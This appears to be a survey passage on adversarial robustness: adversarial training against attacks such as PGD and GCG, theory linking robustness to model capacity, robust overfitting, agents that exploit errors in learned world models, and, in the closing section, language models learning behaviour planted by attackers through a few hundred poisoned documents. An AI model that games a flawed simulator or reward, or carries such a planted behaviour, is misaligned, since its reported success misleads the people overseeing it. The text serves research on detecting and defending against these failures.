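An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, to make a model err. In image recognition the change is often too small to see, whereas anyone would notice the swapped digit that fooled the digit-reading networks. Theory and experiments both suggest that a network needs more capacity to classify adversarial images correctly than to classify ordinary ones. A network with too little capacity may learn nothing when its training includes adversarial images. Networks trained this way also overfit badly, which ordinary image networks rarely do, so extra capacity is not a complete remedy.

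### Searching for the worst change within a limit

Researchers first limit how much an adversary may change an image. The most common rule lets the adversary change each pixel by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. Another rule limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change the rule allows.

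Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum, over permitted changes δ, of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the loss inside the brackets is small for an image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

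The inner maximum is hard to find exactly, so training relies on an approximate attack. The fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit and takes many smaller steps of this kind. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit.

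Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images. The searches ended in many different places, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better than PGD. The restarts support this conjecture but don't prove it, so robust accuracy measured with PGD could still overestimate the true value.

Some defences look strong only because they disable the attack. Papernot and colleagues describe gradient masking, in which a defence flattens the slopes an attack follows but leaves the model's errors in place. An attacker can still find adversarial examples on a substitute model with intact slopes, and many of these will also fool the defended model.

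### Small changes to a sum

A linear classifier shows why small changes can have a large effect. Its score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and the sign of the score decides the class. To lower the score as much as possible, the adversary lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

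An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight of a linear classifier is 0.05 or −0.05, and an adversary can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1. The adversary can move the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.9. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by 0.1 × √784 × 0.05 = 0.14. The adversary's change is 28 times as effective as random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A classifier can therefore be reliable on noisy images and still be easy to attack.

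For a linear model, adversarial training needs no search, because the formula gives the worst change. Write the label y as +1 or −1, so that y × score is positive when the answer is right. Training then uses

y × score − ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

in place of y × score. The subtracted sum is the one that LASSO penalises.

### Tasks that no simple classifier can defend

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks in which a simple classifier can be very accurate but every simple classifier is easy to attack, while a more complex classifier is accurate and robust. In the first task, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n features equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The adversary may change each feature by up to ½.

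Each feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label y, but the sum of the features is informative. The average of y times a feature is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. With 10,001 features, y times their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label about 98% of the time. The adversary can lower y times the sum by 5,000, so robust accuracy is practically zero.

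Using fewer features makes a classifier more robust to the adversary but less accurate. A classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time, and the adversary cannot change that, because moving +1 by ½ leaves it positive. With 101 features, accuracy rises only to 58%, while robust accuracy falls to about one in two million. Nakkiran proves that a trade-off of this kind holds for every classifier that simply adds up a chosen set of the features.

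A slightly more complex classifier that rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes all of the adversary's changes and keeps the full 98% accuracy.

The same task shows how adversarial training can break a model that is too simple. For any weights other than zero, the average of the quantity used in training is at most

0.02 × (|w₁| + … + |w_n|) − 0.5 × (|w₁| + … + |w_n|)

which is negative. With the usual classification loss, a negative average means a higher loss than guessing, because the loss curves upward and so its average is at least the loss at the average. The best the linear model can do is set every weight to zero. Ordinary training would have given a 98% accurate classifier, but adversarial training gives one that has learned nothing.

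Rounding adds only a little complexity, so Nakkiran constructed a second task in which robustness requires far more. Each input has n random bits and one extra number. The label is a fixed function g of the bits, and the extra number is ε if g is 1 and 0 if g is 0. An ordinary classifier can read the label off the extra number without error. But an adversary who can change each number by ε can erase this clue, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. If g is a random function, this requires something like a table with 2ⁿ entries, about a billion for 30 bits.

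The extra number resembles the shortcuts that networks learn from images, since it is easy to read and easy to destroy. Nakkiran acknowledges that nobody expects to find a random function in photographs. A more realistic version would use a function that is merely too hard for networks of the size in use. These constructions prove that lack of capacity could explain why robust classifiers are hard to train, but not that it does.

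### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. According to Nakkiran, a richer class of models might avoid this loss. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no model can avoid it, regardless of its capacity or how much data it has.

In their task, the first feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other d features are weak: each has a standard deviation of 1 and averages η times the label, where η is small. With d at 10,000 and η at 0.03, the average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who may change each feature by 0.06 can make all the weak ones look exactly like those of the opposite class. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 has no real effect on it.

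Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The first feature is misleading in 5% of ordinary examples. A classifier that is wrong on at most 1% of all examples can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so in at least four-fifths of them it follows the weak features against the first. An attacked example whose first feature is right looks just the same: the first feature points one way and the weak ones point the other. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and this time it is wrong. Such cases make up 95% of attacked examples, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (The classifier could spend some of its permitted errors on other examples, but that would gain it less.)

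The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as standard accuracy falls. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have up to 76% robust accuracy, and one that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without an adversary. For a linear classifier on this task, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives less than 1% robust accuracy and adversarial training gives 95%.

The two constructions are nearly alike, since both let a classifier pool many weak features that an adversary can override. However, the attack destroys information only in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Nakkiran's features are exactly +1 or −1, so a feature of 0.5 must have been 1, and a complex enough rule can restore it. The weak features in the second task vary continuously, and after the attack they are indistinguishable from unperturbed features of the other class. Identical inputs can also have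 different labels in this task, so no classifier is right on every possible input. Papernot and colleagues' argument that accuracy and robustness do not really conflict does not apply here, because it relies on such a classifier, which would leave an adversary nothing to exploit.

It is harder to say which construction resembles real images. People can usually recognise an altered photograph, and Nakkiran takes this as evidence that classifiers can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust model would lose the accuracy those features provide.

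Their experiments don't settle the question. When they trained linear classifiers on MNIST, adding weakly predictive features raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness, as we would expect under either account. With deep networks, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. It seems to act as regularisation when data is scarce, but with plenty of data it mainly stops the network from using features that would have helped.

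Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, studied how this cost depends on complexity. They define it as the increase in loss on ordinary data when a model is trained against an adversary. For a linear model that uses m of the M features that matter, with all features varying equally and a standard deviation of 1, they find that the cost is roughly proportional to

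m × (M − m + variance of the noise)

With 100 relevant features and a noise variance of 10, the penalty for robustness is 1,000 for a model that uses ten features, 3,025 for one that uses 55 and 1,000 again for one that uses all 100. The penalty therefore rises with complexity at first and then falls.

The rise occurs, though, because Deng and colleagues set the limit on the adversary's changes in proportion to the typical length of the input, which increases with the number of features. This introduces the factor m. With a fixed limit, only the second factor would remain, and the loss would fall with every relevant feature added. The formula describes only the loss on ordinary data, so it does not show that vulnerability to attack rises and then falls. Deng and colleagues also compared linear and quadratic models, and found that the quadratic model has the lower loss when the true relationship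 is strongly curved but can have the higher loss when it is nearly straight.

### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

A different argument for capacity applies to any model that fits noisy training data very closely. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in the input that caused it. A small L means that small changes to an image have small effects. For n training examples with d dimensions each and a model with p parameters, they prove that fitting the labels more closely than the noise allows requires

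L ≥ a constant × √(nd / p)

up to a factor that depends on logarithms. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels. To fit them smoothly, with L near 1, a model needs about nd.

The proof has two steps. Isoperimetry, the condition on the data, means that a smooth function of many inputs takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. Such a function has little room to rise and fall with the random errors in the labels. For any single function, the probability that it follows the errors closely enough is at most about

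2 × exp(−ε²nd / (10,000 c L²))

where ε is now how far the training error lies below the noise level, and c is a constant that depends on the data. But a model with p parameters can represent many different functions, and their number grows like the exponential of p times a logarithm. One of them can be expected to fit only if there are enough functions to offset the small probability, which means that p times the logarithm must be at least ε²nd / (10,000 c L²). Solving for L gives the bound.

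MNIST has 60,000 training images (n) of 784 pixels each (d), so nd is about 47 million. √(nd/p) is 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters (p) and about 7 for one with a million, and it falls to 1 only at about 47 million. However, the pixels of a digit are far from independent, and many are black in nearly every image. If the digits varied in only 20 ways, d would be 20 and nd would be 1.2 million.

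These numbers illustrate the scaling but are not guarantees, because the theorem does not strictly apply to MNIST. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with explicit constants, dividing ε by 512, and requires nε² to be at least 4,096 × log(16/δ), where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. For a 5% chance and 60,000 images, ε must be at least 0.63. But ε cannot exceed the variance of the label noise, so on a yes-or-no version of the task about one label in five would have to be wrong. Far fewer of MNIST's labels are wrong. Even if the condition held, dividing by 512 would make the bound on L far smaller than 1 for any network of realistic size.

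*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law without the condition on the data, but they all concern models that fit noise. A network that does not fit the noise can be smooth with fewer parameters. Even if a network has a steep slope somewhere, an adversary may not be able to exploit it on most images. The law suggests why large networks might be needed, but experiments are needed to measure how much size helps.

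### Networks of different sizes

Mądry and colleagues compared networks of different capacities and concluded that withstanding strong attacks takes significantly more capacity than classifying ordinary images. Small networks that learned well from ordinary digits could fail to learn anything when trained against PGD, much like the linear model in Nakkiran's first task. They explain that a simple border between classes may be enough to separate the images themselves, but a robust border must also keep every permitted alteration of each image on the correct side, and so may have to bend a great deal.

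The best networks in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" had an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tested. When the attacker had no direct access to the network, accuracy was above 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) compares networks of different sizes, although its main aim was to test whether simpler tasks make classifiers more robust. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, to pick out one CIFAR-10 class, and varied how many labels it used for the rest. The total number of classes ranged from ten down to two, such as "cat" and "other". To make the comparison fair, they counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class. Over 20 random orderings of the classes, going from ten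 classes to six made little difference, but networks with four or two classes were clearly more robust. Without an adversary, having more classes helped slightly.

They then built a ten-class classifier from ten two-class networks, each trained to recognise one class. The classifier picks the class whose network gives the highest score. The table shows its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD.

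| Network | Limit | One ten-class network | Ten two-class networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | total change of 0.5 | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 | total change of 0.5 | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-50 | total change of 0.5 | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| Small CNN | 8/255 per pixel | 30.3% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.9% | 44.7% |

Capacity seems to help up to a point. In the third column, replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 adds 13 to 14 percentage points, but using the much deeper ResNet-50 instead adds almost nothing more. The small network also has a different design, so size may not fully explain the first gain.

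Qian and colleagues see the last column as evidence that simplicity makes classifiers robust. But only each network's task is simpler. The combined classifier has about ten times as many parameters as the single network, and the gain is largest for the small CNN, which had the least capacity to spare, as one would expect if capacity were the limit. A network that separates two classes also has more capacity left for resisting attacks than the same network separating ten. Qian and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the ten networks' slopes point in different directions, so a change that fools one often fails on another. They designed attacks for the combined classifier, which makes it less likely that the gain comes only from confusing a standard attack.

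Comparisons of many ready-made networks show a weaker link between size and robustness. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that larger models within a family tended to keep more of their accuracy under attack, though the effect was sometimes marginal and did not appear in every family. They found little correlation between size and robustness across families. The trend within families is in line with Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

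A measure of the learned function's complexity did better. Khachaturov and Mullins used effective dimensionality, which counts how many directions among a network's parameters the data have actually pinned down. It is the sum, over independent directions, of

λ / (λ + z)

where λ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction and z is a constant. A direction with strong curvature adds nearly 1 and a flat one adds nearly 0. With z at 1, for instance, a model with four directions whose curvatures are 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.001 has an effective dimensionality of about 2.

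Networks with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust. Within the same family, networks with more parameters mostly had lower effective dimensionality than smaller ones, and adversarial training lowered it further. In ResNet-18, a version of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's parameters reduced effective dimensionality by 24% on average, and adding extra data brought the reduction to 29%.

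So a robust network may need a large capacity but still learn a function that is simple by this measure. This need not contradict Mądry and colleagues' account of a more complicated border, because effective dimensionality measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters, while the border's shape depends on the pixels. Khachaturov and Mullins point out that the evidence is only a correlation. ResNet networks on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets did not fit the pattern relating size to effective dimensionality, and the researchers lacked the resources to test the largest current models.

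### Overfitting in adversarial training

Ordinary image networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least get no worse, when training continues after they fit every training image, but this is not true of adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against PGD on house numbers (SVHN), small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and larger photographs (ImageNet). They measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training.

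| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best result came shortly after the first planned reduction in the step size. After that, the networks kept improving against attacks on their training images but got worse against attacks on new ones. Reducing the step size more gradually smoothed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and it lowered the peak.

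Stopping training at the right moment therefore improves robust accuracy a lot. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a newer method that researchers regarded as a substantial improvement. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, but that also depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from choosing when to stop. The stopping points in these comparisons were chosen using the test images, which slightly inflates every method's accuracy. A practitioner would need a separate set of images to choose when to stop.

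Changing the size of the network, including making it smaller, did not stop the decline from overfitting. Penalties on the weights and several ways of altering the training images did not beat early stopping, and combining them with early stopping tended to add little. Only additional unlabelled images sometimes gave a more robust network than early stopping alone, although its performance varied greatly from one point in training to the next.

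That exception is consistent with Papernot and colleagues' point that the extra capacity needs more data, so anyone with a fixed dataset has to compromise. An adversarially trained network has to classify every permitted version of each training image correctly. It can learn to do this for its training images without learning a rule that protects new ones.

### Language models and attackers who also scale

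In language models, the adversary changes words instead of pixels. Howe and colleagues ran the main experiments on size, training Pythia language models as classifiers. According to Khachaturov and Mullins, size alone had little to do with robustness in those results. According to Canale, the experiments also showed that larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but that attacks gained more from additional computing power than adversarial training did.

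Canale reanalysed the data to estimate how the computation needed for defence grows with model size. The models had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the main task was recognising spam. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for text that makes the classifier err. Adversarial training continued until fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded and accuracy on ordinary messages was within two percentage points of its starting value. The computation this took grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much.

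Pretraining, the initial training on general text, takes ten times as much computation for a model ten times as large, because every Pythia model is trained on the same amount of text. As a share of pretraining computation, the defence therefore fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for three other classification tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though one estimate was too uncertain to classify under the rule Canale had registered in advance.

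This does not contradict the finding that attackers gain more, because Canale tested models of every size against an attack of the same length. The attack ran for 128 steps in the main analysis, and for 32 or 64 in variants that each gave an exponent of 0.50. An attacker whose resources grow with the model's size could run it longer. The exponent may also be too low, because smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their costs. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same training schedule, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be informative.

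How well the defence worked also depended on the attack used in training. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35% across all model sizes.

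## Agents that exploit errors in a learned simulator

An agent is a program that chooses actions. It can end up searching for a neural network's errors just by training in a simulator built from the network's predictions, much as researchers search for errors on purpose when they attack an image classifier.

In model-based reinforcement learning, a network called a world model first learns from recorded experience to predict what happens next. Given a state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and an action, it outputs the next state and often a reward. Feeding each predicted state back in produces an imagined run of any length. A planner can compare many imagined runs and carry out the actions from the best one. Alternatively, reinforcement learning can train a policy, the rule by which the agent acts, on imagined runs alone. Both approaches reduce the need for real experience,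 which is slow and expensive to collect with a robot.

Both also push the agent toward the world model's mistakes, much as training against a reward model pushes a language model toward overestimated answers. An exact formula in Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), *MOPO*, shows how. On average,

predicted return − true return = γ × the sum, over the steps of the imagined run, of [V(predicted next state) − V(actual next state)]

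The return is the total reward, V(s) is the reward the agent would really collect from state s onward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count less. An error about the colour of a wall adds nothing to the sum, but an error that puts a cube in the robot's hand adds a lot. Because the sum covers the steps the agent takes inside the simulator, training can raise the predicted return either by making the agent act better or by steering it to steps where the bracket is positive.

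If the agent then acts in the real world, the new data can correct the mistake. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so it gets no such correction.

### Monsters that do not shoot

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a simulated version of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

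A random policy played 10,000 games, and one network learned to compress each recorded frame into 64 numbers. A second network, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent was a linear formula with 1,088 parameters, and it trained entirely in games simulated by the second network.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the agent's access to the simulator's internal signals, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. The agent was able to exploit the simulator even though the simulator had about 1,500 times as many parameters.

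To fix this, they made the simulator more random. The network gives a probability for each of several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the simulator chooses among them. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a monster has a 10% chance of shooting. At τ = 0.5 the chance falls to 1.2%, at τ = 0.1 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion, and at τ = 1.3 it rises to 16%.

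The table gives average survival times, with the spread between games after the ± sign. The real scores come from 100 games each.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

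At the two lowest temperatures, the agent was nearly perfect in the simulator and slightly worse than random play in the real game. This gap is partly due to a failure of the simulator rather than an exploit the agent found. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at τ = 0.1 the simulated monsters don't shoot fireballs, no matter what the agent does, so almost any policy survives and the agent learns nothing about fireballs.

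At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in the simulator. Tricks that depend on one exact prediction work less often when the predictions vary, so the agent gains more from learning to dodge. At 1.30, the simulator was so difficult that the agent learned less, though its real scores varied less. The simulated scores could not have shown which temperature was best, because the highest simulated score came with the lowest real score.

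### Between too simple and too flexible

Adding randomness everywhere makes the simulator harder even where its predictions are good. It would be better to know which predictions are unreliable, and some simple models provide this information. A Gaussian process, for example, interpolates between recorded examples, and its predictions become less certain further from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes such models as very quick to learn from little data but poor at complex or abrupt behaviour, such as a foot hitting the ground. A Gaussian process slightly outperformed the paper's own method on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, but took too much computation to run on the three harder tasks. A linear model was too simple to control the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

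Neural networks can represent abrupt behaviour, but they overfit when data are scarce, as they always are early in training. Earlier researchers had often found that simple linear models, refitted for each moment of the task, controlled robots better than networks did. An overfitted network makes confident predictions about actions it has no data on, and Yu and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit those predictions.

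Chua and colleagues kept the flexible networks but trained several of them, so that disagreement among them would show where data were lacking. Their method, PETS, first makes five training sets from the N transitions recorded so far. Each set consists of N random draws with replacement, so some transitions appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. PETS then trains one network on each set.

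For every number in the next state, a network outputs a mean and a variance. Its loss on one example is

(mean − actual value)² / variance + log(variance)

Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, and the loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error. The network therefore learns to predict a large variance where outcomes are random, but the predicted variance does not show whether the network has seen enough data.

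That information comes from comparing the five networks. In a familiar situation, they might predict a robot's next speed as 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, because the data constrain them all. In an unfamiliar situation, they might predict 1, 4, 2, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The overall uncertainty, as a variance, is the average of the variances that the networks predict plus the variance of their means, and more data shrinks only the second part.

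To test a sequence of actions, the planner starts twenty imagined copies of the robot from the current state and moves each one forward using one of the five networks. It averages the reward over the copies, adjusts the sequence, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then the planner starts again. If one network's errors favour the agent, they raise the reward only for the copies that use that network. In an unfamiliar region the copies' states also diverge, so steps far in the future have less influence on which sequence the planner chooses.

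On the half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn directly from experience, without a world model. PETS reached the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization within 100 trials on all four tasks. A single network that predicted one definite outcome did worst among the versions that Chua and colleagues compared. Adding predicted variances or using an ensemble each helped, and using both was best on every task except the pole.

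The uncertainty estimates can fail. Chua and colleagues found that a network's predicted variance can take any value on inputs outside its training data, and sometimes collapsed to zero, so they kept it within the range seen in training. The networks can also agree and all be wrong, like the ensembles of image classifiers that shared one shortcut. A planner can still exploit one network's overestimate when the predictions are averaged. If four networks predict a reward of 0 for a plan and one predicts 100, the average is 20, and the planner will choose that plan over a safe one worth 15.

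### Charging for uncertainty

Yu and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each imagined step:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u estimates how wrong the world model may be about that step, and λ sets how much this uncertainty lowers the reward. Suppose a robot can run steadily, as it often did in the recordings, or try a leap that it rarely made. The world model predicts a total reward of 80 for running, with a total uncertainty of 10, and a total reward of 120 for leaping, with a total uncertainty of 90.

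| λ | Steady run | Leap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 | Leap |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | Tie |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | Steady run |

If λ × u is at least as large as the effect of the error at every step, the penalised total is a lower bound on the true return. At λ = 1, running will then earn at least 70, whereas the leap may earn as little as 30. But the leap might be worth 120, in which case an agent that runs earns 40 points less than it could have. Yu and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the chosen policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the other policy's total uncertainty. The chosen policy should therefore do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is usually accurate in the situations that policy encountered.

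Under the theory, λ should be very high. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ at 0.99, λ would be 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This estimate has no guarantee, and it relies on the predicted variances that Chua and colleagues had found unreliable far from the data. It also doesn't directly measure disagreement between the networks.

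The penalised method still beat the same kind of training without a penalty in eleven of twelve tests, each of which paired a simulated robot with a set of recorded data. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For the half-cheetah with mostly good recordings, the score rose from 9.7 without the penalty to 63.3 with it, though results varied widely between runs. For a one-legged hopper with similar recordings, the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7, and simply imitating the recordings scored 111.9.

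The penalty was most valuable when the agent had to do something new. Yu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run at an angle, using recordings of running forward. The best recorded run scored 2,312 points under the new goal. The robot scored 14 points when trained without a penalty and 2,531 when trained with one. A penalty can therefore allow unfamiliar actions if the world model predicts them well. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the approach to real robots.

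### Exploits in recent video models

World models for robots now often predict video, or a compressed form of it, and agents still exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy moved a humanoid robot's hand into a lifting pose, and in the world model a box teleported into the robot's grasp. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a gripper missed a cube but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a policy learned to move in front of a cube because the first version of the video model misjudged such movements.

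In each case the researchers recorded what really happened when the agent acted and trained the world model on it, as developers retrain a reward model on a policy's new answers. In the cube experiment, one version of this method raised success on hard tasks from 66.6% to 84.8% for one world model and from 83.4% to 88.6% for another. The researchers ran two rounds and kept the one that did better in validation, but they could not say when exploitation would return.

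*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often planners choose plans that succeed only in the world model's predictions. In one comparison of three conditions, the final rates of such plans were 52%, 16% and 7%. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of them. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a less reliable figure. It reports imagined rewards 50 times as high as real ones in a system called DreamerV3, but the real rewards were close to zero, so the absolute error may have been small.

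Other researchers measure the errors that an agent could exploit, without training an agent to find them. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a robot model called Cosmos Policy on 231 failed attempts and found that its value predictions were too optimistic for 71.4% of them. Further training cut this to 28.1%, but the share of attempts with overly optimistic predicted video fell only from 58.0% to 45.0%. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and actual success rates for four robot policies. A line fitted to the baseline world model's results predicts an 18% success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time, but is about right for one that always succeeds. The model overestimated bad policies the most because it showed failed grasps as successful.

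### Whether scale has reduced exploitation

No test in this work varies only a world model's size and measures exploitation. The nearest comparison, in *MiraBench* (2026), found optimistic errors in 83.3% of clips from DreamDojo-2B and 3.4% of clips from Wan2.1-14B. The names indicate 2 and 14 billion parameters, but the models also differ in design, and there were only about thirty clips from each.

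Larger world models do not always produce better agents. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trained agents inside simulators of Atari games. Smaller simulators produced better agents in Amidar and Qbert, while a larger one produced a better agent in DemonAttack. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training inside an inaccurate video model improved a robot policy's success by 0.8% on one group of tasks, and training inside two more accurate versions improved it by 13.8% and 33.4%. Those versions were trained on more relevant data, so the gain came from accuracy, not size.

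Better accuracy is unlikely to eliminate exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. For example, a change to a policy might raise its predicted return but lower its true return. When policies can vary continuously, the only models that are not exploitable are, roughly, those that rank every policy correctly and those that rank them all equal.

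This theorem counts even tiny reversals, so it does not show that a good world model will do serious harm. The same work proves that harmful reversals stay below a chosen size if the agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead. A more accurate model lets the agent plan further ahead. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a ten-step run is entirely right about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step run about 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the hundred-step run is entirely right about 90% of the time. But an agent that uses the better model to plan further ahead may be no safer.

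Keeping simulated runs short is a common defence. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual returns were close on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and attributes this to planning only a short distance ahead and replanning at every step. *WoVR* (2026) starts imagined robot runs from selected points in a task, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead scores how likely a predicted video is to be wrong and uses the score in training, much like the penalty for uncertainty. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict filter of this kind throws away useful experience, while a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict.

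Researchers know less about language models that simulate software for other agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) simulates seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and command-line terminals. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025), training an agent only on such simulations raised its success rate on a test of phone tasks from 0% to 9%. But *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' errors build up over long simulations. Nobody had systematically measured the accuracy of simulated responses before *EnvSimBench* (2026), which checks them against running software. It does not test the simulator on the actions that an agent would seek out during training.

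## Large networks that memorise noise and planted data

Agents mostly exploit learned simulators where the network has seen too little data. But a large network can also learn too much from its data, including wrong labels and behaviour that an attacker has planted. Memorised errors often do less harm than the classical account of overfitting predicts, but planted examples can do more harm because a language model can learn a hidden behaviour from a few hundred documents among billions of words.

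### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes. The labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. The researchers trained standard image networks on these labels without changing the training settings. The table shows their results without explicit regularisation.

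| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
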